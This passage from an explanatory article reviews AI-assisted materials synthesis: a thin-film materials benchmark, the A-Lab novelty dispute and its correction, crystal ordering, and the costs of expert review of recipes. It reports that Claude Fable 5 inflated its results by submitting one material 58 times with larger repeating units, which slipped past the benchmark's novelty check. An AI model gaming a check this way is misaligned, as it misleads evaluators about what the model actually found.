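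*Interpretable physics-informed retrieval-augmented generation language model...* (2026) reports five new compounds made with guidance from a similar system, which draws on records for 13,820 crystals. The five compounds show that such a system can help, but the abstract doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unclear.

### One plausible recipe for more than 500 materials

Models do much worse when they also choose the target. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether they can find new electrical insulators that conduct heat well, for use between stacked computer chips. Each material's calculated thermal conductivity, dielectric constant and stiffness must meet set limits, and the model must supply a recipe for making the material as a thin film. Seven models found more than 500 materials between them, but only one material, from GPT-5.6 Sol, came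 with a plausible recipe.

Specialists in thin-film deposition wrote the rubric, and a model judge applied it. The specialists reviewed and calibrated the judge's grading. Discovered Materials published the verdicts for four of the models:

| Model | Critically flawed | Could be tried but unlikely to work | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 143 | 20 | 0 |
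| Claude Opus 5 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

The judge found critical flaws in 465 of these 510 recipes, or 91%. (The page's stated totals for the two Claude models differ slightly from the sums of their verdicts.) The most common flaw was that the recipe had no reasonable way of forming the intended phase.

"Plausible" means a reviewer would be willing to try the recipe. Discovered Materials describes its attempt to make the one material as under way and reports no product, so the benchmark has no laboratory success rate yet. The judge could also be too strict, and only trials of rejected recipes would show how many of them work.

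The low score may partly reflect the materials themselves. The benchmark requires a material to be dynamically stable, meaning its atoms return to their places after a small push. A material can pass that test and still tend strongly to turn into other compounds, and such a material may have no good recipe. The unknown oxides at Johns Hopkins at least belonged to a family that chemists already knew how to make.

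The benchmark's own novelty check also failed in one early run, when Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating units. The check compared only the repeating units, so it counted each version as new.

### A-Lab's 41 compounds

A laboratory trial can also fail silently if the product is misidentified. The best-known dispute concerns A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, which mixes powders, heats them, measures the products and decides what to try next. Its developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, originally claimed in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) that it had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

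A-Lab's recipes came from two machine-learning models and a planning program, not a chatbot. One model, trained on published syntheses, looked for similar materials and suggested precursors by analogy. The other predicted the firing temperature. If none of these recipes, up to five per target, gave a product that was more than half target material, the planning program used calculated energies and the results so far to suggest new ones.

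Software also identified the products. A-Lab had no measured diffraction patterns for its targets, so it calculated the expected patterns from the predicted crystal structures. Machine-learning models compared these with the patterns measured from the products, and automated Rietveld refinement checked the match.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the diffraction data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They concluded that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with a disordered structure, not the ordered ones A-Lab was aiming for. Most of the rest had also been reported in the literature, and Leeman and colleagues found no new materials. They count 43 claims in their abstract, probably because A-Lab's developers made two more targets by hand after the robots had failed.

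### Ordered and disordered crystals

When a crystal contains equal amounts of two metals, each metal can have its own set of sites, which makes the structure ordered, or the two can share the same sites at random, which makes it disordered. Both structures have the same formula and most of their diffraction peaks are in the same places, but the ordered one has some extra peaks. Calculated databases list ordered structures because the standard calculations can't place a fraction of an atom on a site.

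The extra peaks can be very weak. X-rays scatter from electrons, so an atom's contribution is roughly proportional to its atomic number, Z. In the simplest case, where two elements alternate on equal numbers of sites, the strength of an extra peak relative to a main peak is about:

(Z₁ − Z₂)² / (Z₁ + Z₂)²

For molybdenum (atomic number 42) and iridium (77), the X-ray peaks that distinguish an ordered structure from a disordered one are about 9% as strong as the main peaks, which is easy to see. For iron (26) and cobalt (27), they are only 0.04% as strong and would normally disappear in the noise. A program that fits only the ordered structure can therefore get a good match from a disordered sample.

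In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) made Hf2MoIr. Its predicted structure, in which molybdenum and iridium are ordered, should produce an extra diffraction peak at 23.6°. The peak was missing, so the two metals were disordered. In two alloys of aluminium, iron and cobalt, the researchers could not determine whether the iron and cobalt were ordered.

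Whether a disordered product counts as a failure depends on what the chemist wanted. Someone who needs a powder of a certain composition may be satisfied. But if the chemist wanted a useful property calculated for the ordered crystal, the disordered one may not have it, and reporting the synthesis as a success would be misleading.

### The correction

A-Lab's developers responded with a formal correction. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of laboratory automation, dates it to 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that by "novel" they meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The correction replaces "novel" with "inorganic" in the paper's original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

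The developers also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked that work. The developers dropped one compound, Zn2Cr3FeO8, because A-Lab's training data had included it by mistake. That left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. They confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive, because each target's pattern was too similar to those of other known compounds.

| What counts as a success | Result |
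|---|---|
| Original claim | 41 of 58 targets |
| Target present, whether ordered or partly disordered | 36 of 57 targets (63%) |
| New to science, according to Leeman and colleagues | None |
| A recipe that produced its target | 30% of 353 recipes |

The correction largely settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour. A-Lab's developers don't concede in it that the products were wrong, because they count a partly disordered version of a target as the target. The two sides could therefore agree about what was in a crucible and still disagree about whether the synthesis had worked. The corrected article also reports prominent by-products in many of the 36 samples, so "success" doesn't mean that the product was pure. A copy on PubMed Central still claims 41 novel compounds in its summary line, where a reader or a language model could easily pick up the claim.

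The last row of the table matters most to a chemist with one recipe and one furnace. A-Lab made 63% of its targets partly because it could try several recipes for each. Literature-based recipes produced 30 of the 36 confirmed compounds, and the planning program's recipes produced the other six.

A-Lab failed to make 17 targets. The developers blame slow reactions for 11 of the failures. They made two more targets, including Mg3NiO4, by regrinding some of the failed products by hand and firing them at higher temperatures. A-Lab's planning program could not suggest regrinding. In the attempts at CaCr2P2O9, the ammonium phosphate precursors evaporated and changed the proportions of the mixture, much as lithium loss does in Li7La3Zr2O12. For three other targets, the developers suspect that the energy calculations were wrong, in which case a better recipe would not have helped.

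### A stricter test of predicted materials

Di Gianluca and colleagues tested how often predicted compounds form under a strict definition of success. They chose 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable, and made samples by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. No language model wrote the procedures, so the results concern the choice of targets and the identification of products.

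| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted ordered structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another solid solution | 1 |
| A mixture without the predicted structure | 11 |
| Something unidentified, but not the predicted structure | 4 |

The team's own definition of success requires a compound to have the predicted ordered structure and be new to science. Three of the 34 compounds (9%) clearly meet it. About 16 (47%) would count if disordered versions were also accepted and novelty didn't matter, as in A-Lab's corrected figures.

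The choice of targets can matter just as much. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in the intended structure, all from a chemical family that specialists understand well. Another group attempted 15 sulfides and selenides in combinations of elements with no known compounds, and none formed. A laboratory that reports only its success rate could therefore look very good or very bad depending on its targets, even with the same skill and equipment.

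Checking for novelty was also difficult. The team had used the databases to filter out known compounds, but a later, more thorough literature search found earlier reports of three of their products. One of these, YSnCu, was already in the standard collection of measured crystal structures, yet the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical".

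## When is expert review worth its cost?

An expert who stops a bad recipe saves the laboratory a trial. But reviewing also takes time, and some recipes that experts reject would have worked. Whether review is worthwhile depends on what a trial and a review cost, how many of the recipes work, and how well the expert can predict which ones will. Laboratories have published scattered figures on costs and success rates, but estimates of the expert's accuracy are still mostly guesswork.

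### What a trial costs

Making a ceramic by hand takes days. In *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, a Johns Hopkins team (Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues, 2026) compared a chemist with language models and printed the chemist's recipe for BaCeO3. The furnace heats at 100 °C an hour to 900 °C, holds for 12 hours and cools at the same rate, which takes about 30 hours. If the product isn't mostly the target, the chemist grinds it again and fires it at 1000 °C, which takes another 31 or 32 hours. Each X-ray scan took 15 minutes. The team also ran every recipe twice to check that the written instructions were complete enough to repeat.

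Nobody has to watch the furnace, so the hands-on work is much shorter than the synthesis itself. For comparison, *Establishing and testing a robot-based platform to enable the automated production* reports that a technician making nanoparticles in liquid spent 34 to 66 minutes on each synthesis by hand, depending on skill, and about 22 minutes with a robot. The whole synthesis took about 80 minutes longer with the robot.

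Automated trials can be very cheap. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that ran an organic reaction on RoboChem-Flex, a robot that pumps reagents through a tube under bright light. Results arrived about once an hour. The model calls cost $109.55, or about $4.80 for each of the 23 valid runs, and the chemicals cost even less, so each run cost less than $10, excluding wages and equipment. The campaign still took more than five days, because the platform was in use for only 34 hours and was idle on most nights and during a long hardware preparation.

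The RoboChem Flex platform itself costs about $5,000 to build, according to the Van ’t Hoff Institute for Molecular Sciences' *RoboChem Flex democratisation of the autonomous synthesis robot* (2026). Chemistry World's *‘Human-in-the-loop’ approach could cut costs of robotic labs by 90%* (2026) reports that chemists can run its samples on shared analytical instruments, so the low price depends partly on which instruments the department already owns.

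*Syndirella*, on robotic synthesis of small organic molecules, reports a cost per compound of €6.11 for technician time, reagents and consumables, plus about €42 for reactants. The equipment cost €36,600, which adds €40 per compound if a laboratory makes 915 of them. The products are crude mixtures, so purification would cost extra.

Other laboratories report speed rather than cost. A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a system that tested 30 catalysts in two hours and cut a search from 60 weeks to five, although the 60 weeks is a guess at how long conventional work would have taken.

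These figures can leave out the cost of expertise. *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) reports a set-up cost of about €2,500 and a time of 44 minutes per sample, but lists a team of six, including two robot experts and a beamline scientist. *Artificial Intelligence Paradigms for Next-Generation Metal–Organic Framework Research* cites the chemist Andrew Cooper, who considers specialised expertise a bigger barrier to automating synthesis than cost.

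### What a review costs

The best estimate of the time needed to review a recipe is 23 minutes, the average for AlchemyBench's experts. If writing a rubric takes ten hours and the laboratory uses it for 100 recipes, that adds six minutes per recipe.

Möller and colleagues cite a search for better catalysts in which human experts spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, or 13 minutes per experiment, while a language model needed about one hour in total. This time was spent choosing experiments, not reviewing recipes. The model also made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught, and the experts' best catalyst was more active on average than those from two runs of the model.

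### The break-even rule

Let a trial cost C and a review cost c, and let p be the share of recipes that work. The expert passes a share s of the working recipes and stops a share t of the failing ones. Without review, one success costs C/p on average. With review, the laboratory pays c for every recipe and then tries two groups: working recipes that pass, a share ps of the total, and failing recipes that slip through, a share (1 − p)(1 − t). The cost per success is:

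[c + C(ps + (1 − p)(1 − t))] / (ps)

This is lower than C/p when:

c/C < (1 − p)(s + t − 1)

The term 1 − p is the share of recipes that fail, and s + t − 1 measures how well the expert separates good recipes from bad. The second term is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who passes recipes at random, since that reviewer passes the same share of good and bad recipes. A random reviewer can't lower the cost per success, even if the review is free.

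Suppose, for illustration, that the expert passes 90% of working recipes and stops 60% of failing ones, and that a review costs 5% of a trial. If 25 of 100 recipes work, the expert passes an average of 22.5 working recipes and 30 failing ones, so the laboratory runs 52.5 trials. Including the reviews, each success costs 2.56C instead of 4C, where C is the cost of one trial, but the laboratory loses 2.5 working recipes.

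| Share of recipes that work | Trials per 100 recipes | Working recipes lost | Cost per success without review | Cost per success with review | Review pays if c/C is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 1 | 10C | 5.56C | 0.45 |
| 25% | 52.5 | 2.5 | 4C | 2.56C | 0.375 |
| 50% | 65 | 5 | 2C | 1.56C | 0.25 |
| 75% | 77.5 | 7.5 | 1.33C | 1.22C | 0.125 |
| 90% | 85 | 9 | 1.11C | 1.11C | 0.05 |

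At Johns Hopkins, the models' first-round recipes succeeded 75% of the time for known oxides and 22% for unknown ones. If experts were equally accurate on both, review would save much more on new materials. But they may well be less accurate on new materials. If their accuracy there were s = 0.8 and t = 0.3, the limit at p = 0.25 would fall from 0.375 to 0.075.

The rule can also be applied to time. With the original values of s and t, a 23-minute review is worthwhile at p = 0.25 only if a trial takes more than 61 minutes of equally paid time, and at p = 0.75 only if it takes more than three hours. Review is therefore borderline at best for a nanoparticle synthesis that takes a technician 34 to 66 minutes. Reviewing each flow-reactor run is not worthwhile, because at $50 an hour a review would cost $19, about twice as much as the chemicals and model calls.

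A 30-step organic route can justify hours of expert review. If the route took a chemist 160 hours, an expert could spend up to eight hours reviewing it and still break even when 90% of routes work. The review could take longer if fewer routes worked.

Furnace time may matter more than wages. Firing 100 recipes one at a time in one furnace, at 29.5 hours each, would take about 123 days. Reviewing them first would take 38 hours, and firing only the 52.5 that pass at p = 0.25 would take 65 days. The saving is smaller if samples can share a firing, which requires recipes with the same temperatures and atmosphere.

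### Damage and contamination

A failed recipe can cost more than the trial itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a mistaken instruction to laboratory machines can break them, use up rare materials or put people at risk. If D is the average extra damage from each failing recipe that someone carries out, the rule becomes:

c < (1 − p)(s + t − 1)(C + D)

Suppose one failing recipe in 50 ruins equipment that costs as much as 100 trials. Then D is 2C, and the most that a laboratory should pay for a review triples. At p = 0.75, it rises from 0.125C to 0.375C. This assumes the expert stops recipes that would damage equipment as often as those that would fail harmlessly. A blocking criterion, such as one about the crucible, could stop a larger share of the damaging recipes.

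Software can easily prevent some equipment damage. RoboChem-Flex's control program rejects conditions that the hardware can't deliver, and a technician has to confirm the layout of the vials before a campaign starts. In Möller and colleagues' campaign, the operator's instructions allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but the lamps had only five settings. The agent found this in the platform's description of its hardware and planned accordingly. Such checks block commands that the hardware can't carry out, but they wouldn't catch a feasible command that makes the wrong compound.

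The cost of contamination is harder to estimate because the problem can surface several manufacturing steps later. Yanguas-Gil raises this risk for semiconductor factories but gives no cost figures. Suppose a bad film recipe has a 1% chance of contaminating a reactor, and the factory processes 20 more batches before a test reveals it. If each batch is worth 50 trials, the expected damage from a bad recipe is 10C. Even at p = 0.9, a review could cost up to 0.55C and still be worthwhile, eleven times the limit without contamination. A hazard to people is a reason for review regardless of the rule's result.

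### How accurate are the experts?

There seems to be no published study in which a laboratory carried out every recipe that experts had reviewed, including the ones they rejected, so s and t are unknown for human reviewers.

Armstrong and colleagues collected 1,040 ratings of 148 key steps from ten chemists, who didn't know which steps came from published syntheses and which came from SynthEx, the team's planner. The only difference the team considers real was in strategic value, and it was small and varied between chemists. The published steps had all worked for somebody, but nobody has tried the planner's routes. The chemists may have rated the two groups as equally feasible because most of the planner's steps would work, or because many would fail and the chemists couldn't spot them.

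A laboratory can't measure s by trying only the recipes that pass. In the example with p = 0.25, its success rate would rise from 25% to 43%, but it wouldn't know that it had discarded 2.5 working recipes.

Trying all 100 recipes would give s + t − 1 a standard error of about 0.08 at the assumed accuracy, small enough to distinguish the assumed value of 0.5 from chance. Testing human judges on this scale is feasible, since van Tilborg and colleagues carried out 240 syntheses to test a model judge.

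A busy laboratory could instead try one in ten of the rejected recipes. At p = 0.25, this adds about five trials per 100 recipes and raises the cost per success from 2.56C to 2.74C. The laboratory would need a few hundred recipes to learn much, because only about 5% of the rejects would work.

### The case for testing everything

Under the break-even rule, expert review is not worth its cost when trials are cheap enough. *Binding‐Site Purification of Actives (B‐SPA) Enables Efficient Large‐Scale Progression of Fragment Hits* describes thousands of organic reactions run on a low-cost pipetting robot. The first three rounds used one or two steps per target and succeeded 83%, 69% and 97% of the time. At a 97% success rate, a review with the assumed accuracy would have to cost less than 1.5% as much as a trial to be worthwhile. Three later rounds with longer routes succeeded 39%, 59% and 78%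 of the time, so review could have caught more failures there.

But those chemists had worked out the reactions by hand first, so they applied their expertise once to a whole family of recipes. Their test for success was also lenient. They checked the crude mixture for the target's expected mass, but a molecule with the same atoms connected differently has the same mass, so cheap trials with weak measurements like this can miss silent failures.

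Some procedures also can't be tested cheaply. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020) noted that relatively few procedures can be automated cheaply, and called multi-step synthesis especially difficult. Robots have improved since, but the cheapest automated trials still mostly involve pumping or pipetting liquids. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (2026) reports 352 powder samples from an automated laboratory where measurement was only partly automated.

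Automated results also need expert review. The first run in Möller and colleagues' campaign gave a yield of exactly zero, although the analysis was marked as passing. The zero could have meant that no product formed or that the software missed the product's signal. At the operator's request, the agent checked the raw spectrum and found no product peak, so the zero was probably real. A public dispute over how to interpret A-Lab's results ended in a correction.

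A laboratory with cheap trials might do better to review batches than individual recipes. *AlphaLab* (2026) suggests that a brief human check every 15 to 20 experiments is enough to catch strategic mistakes. In one of its campaigns, an agent spent 14 of 50 experiments on a type of adjustment that never helped. These were machine-learning experiments, so the interval may not suit chemistry. If each check took 23 minutes, it would add less than two minutes per experiment. Batch review can still miss errors. Chemists overlooked incompatible ingredients when they approved Google and Molecule.one's 384 experiments.

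A second argument is that failures teach chemists something. *Return on Experiment* (2026) criticises the usual ways of scoring automated laboratories, such as the best yield, because they ignore how much a laboratory learns for its money. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) includes learning in a formula for choosing the next experiment:

value = expected benefit + η × information − λ × cost − κ × risk

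The weights η, λ and κ set how much each term counts. If a failed trial yields information worth V, the failure cost in the break-even rule falls from C + D to C + D − V. Review then saves less, and it saves nothing once V reaches C + D.

The more surprising a failure is, the more we learn from it. A trial with even odds of success gives one bit of information on average, while a trial with a 5% chance gives 0.29 bits. A ceramist would learn almost nothing from firing Li7La3Zr2O12 at 550 °C. Recipes that experts disagree about are better candidates for a trial. But some surprises come only from trying recipes that experts would have rejected. Van Tilborg and colleagues learned that one of their oxides forms only at low temperature because they fired every mixture under the same 30 profiles.

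The flow-chemistry campaign hints that failed runs can be useful. In a human-directed search on the same reaction, 27 of 50 runs gave zero yield, compared with two of the agent's runs, yet the human-directed search reached a yield of 70.9% and the agent reached 58.8%. Part of the gap came from running more experiments, but the human-directed search was still ahead, at 63.9%, at the same spending on consumables. The comparison proves little about failures in general because it covers only one campaign on each side and the agent's conditions used less reagent.

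A failed trial is useful only if whoever plans the next one learns from it. Möller and colleagues cite a study in which researchers randomly shuffled the measured results before giving them to a language-model agent. The agent's choices were about as good as with the unshuffled results, so it had apparently been relying on its training instead.

The most serious objection to review is that experts may reject unusual recipes that would work. The two recipes for BaCeO3 show how easily this could happen. The chemist set a maximum of 1000 °C in flowing oxygen, while the model's recipe specified 1200 to 1400 °C in air. Both gave the pure compound, so a reviewer who insisted on the chemist's conditions would have wrongly rejected the model's recipe.

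Such losses matter less when the laboratory can easily replace a lost recipe. In the example with p = 0.25, testing everything costs 42.5C more than review and gives 2.5 more successes, so each extra success costs 17C. Since a model can write another recipe almost for free, a laboratory would usually do better to review a new batch. At p = 0.75, an extra success costs only 2.33C, so testing everything is reasonable if recipes are scarce.

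This calculation treats lost recipes as random, but they probably aren't. If a material can be made only by an unusual method, experts might reject every recipe that works, and new batches wouldn't help. Rejecting recipes only on blocking criteria that have a clear physical reason should reduce this risk. Other doubtful recipes can go to the end of the queue.

### A five-stage evaluation

A laboratory can also test the model before it reviews any individual recipe. Yanguas-Gil's August 2026 review proposes five stages for doing so:

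1. Experts grade the model's answers to open questions about one synthesis technique. Each question goes to the model separately, because earlier questions in a conversation can affect later answers.
2. The model answers multiple-choice and numerical questions, with another model helping to score them. This can extend the test to thousands of questions, some of them generated from research papers.
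3. The model translates direct instructions into commands for a tool, such as setting a power of 100 W for ten minutes.
4. The model receives only the desired result, such as a film of alumina, and has to work out the commands.
5. The model runs a series of experiments on a simulated tool, which returns realistic measurements until the model meets its goal.

The third and fourth stages need no connection to the equipment, because a program can compare the commands with the correct ones. The simulated tool in the last stage should cover a wide range of behaviour, but it doesn't have to copy a particular reactor. Yanguas-Gil also recommends repeating the tests whenever the model, prompt or tools change, and checking whether an agent stops or asks for clarification when it is unsure.

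A recipe rubric fits best in the first stage, if some of the questions ask for complete recipes. Experts would apply it there and find which questions they disagree on. In the second stage, a model judge could apply the same rubric to many more recipes, after its grades are compared with the experts'. The rubric would also be useful in the fourth stage for techniques such as furnace synthesis, where one target can have several good recipes. In the last stage, the simulation measures the result directly, but a rubric could still cover what the simulation leaves out, such as damp lanthanum oxide.

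The time these tests take is spread over every recipe the model writes afterwards. If experts spent 23 minutes on each of 70 recipes, the total would be about 27 hours, or 1.6 minutes per recipe for a laboratory that later used 1,000. The results could also give a rough idea of how often the model's recipes are sound, and therefore whether reviewing each one is likely to be worthwhile. They can't provide p itself, because none of the five stages includes a real synthesis.
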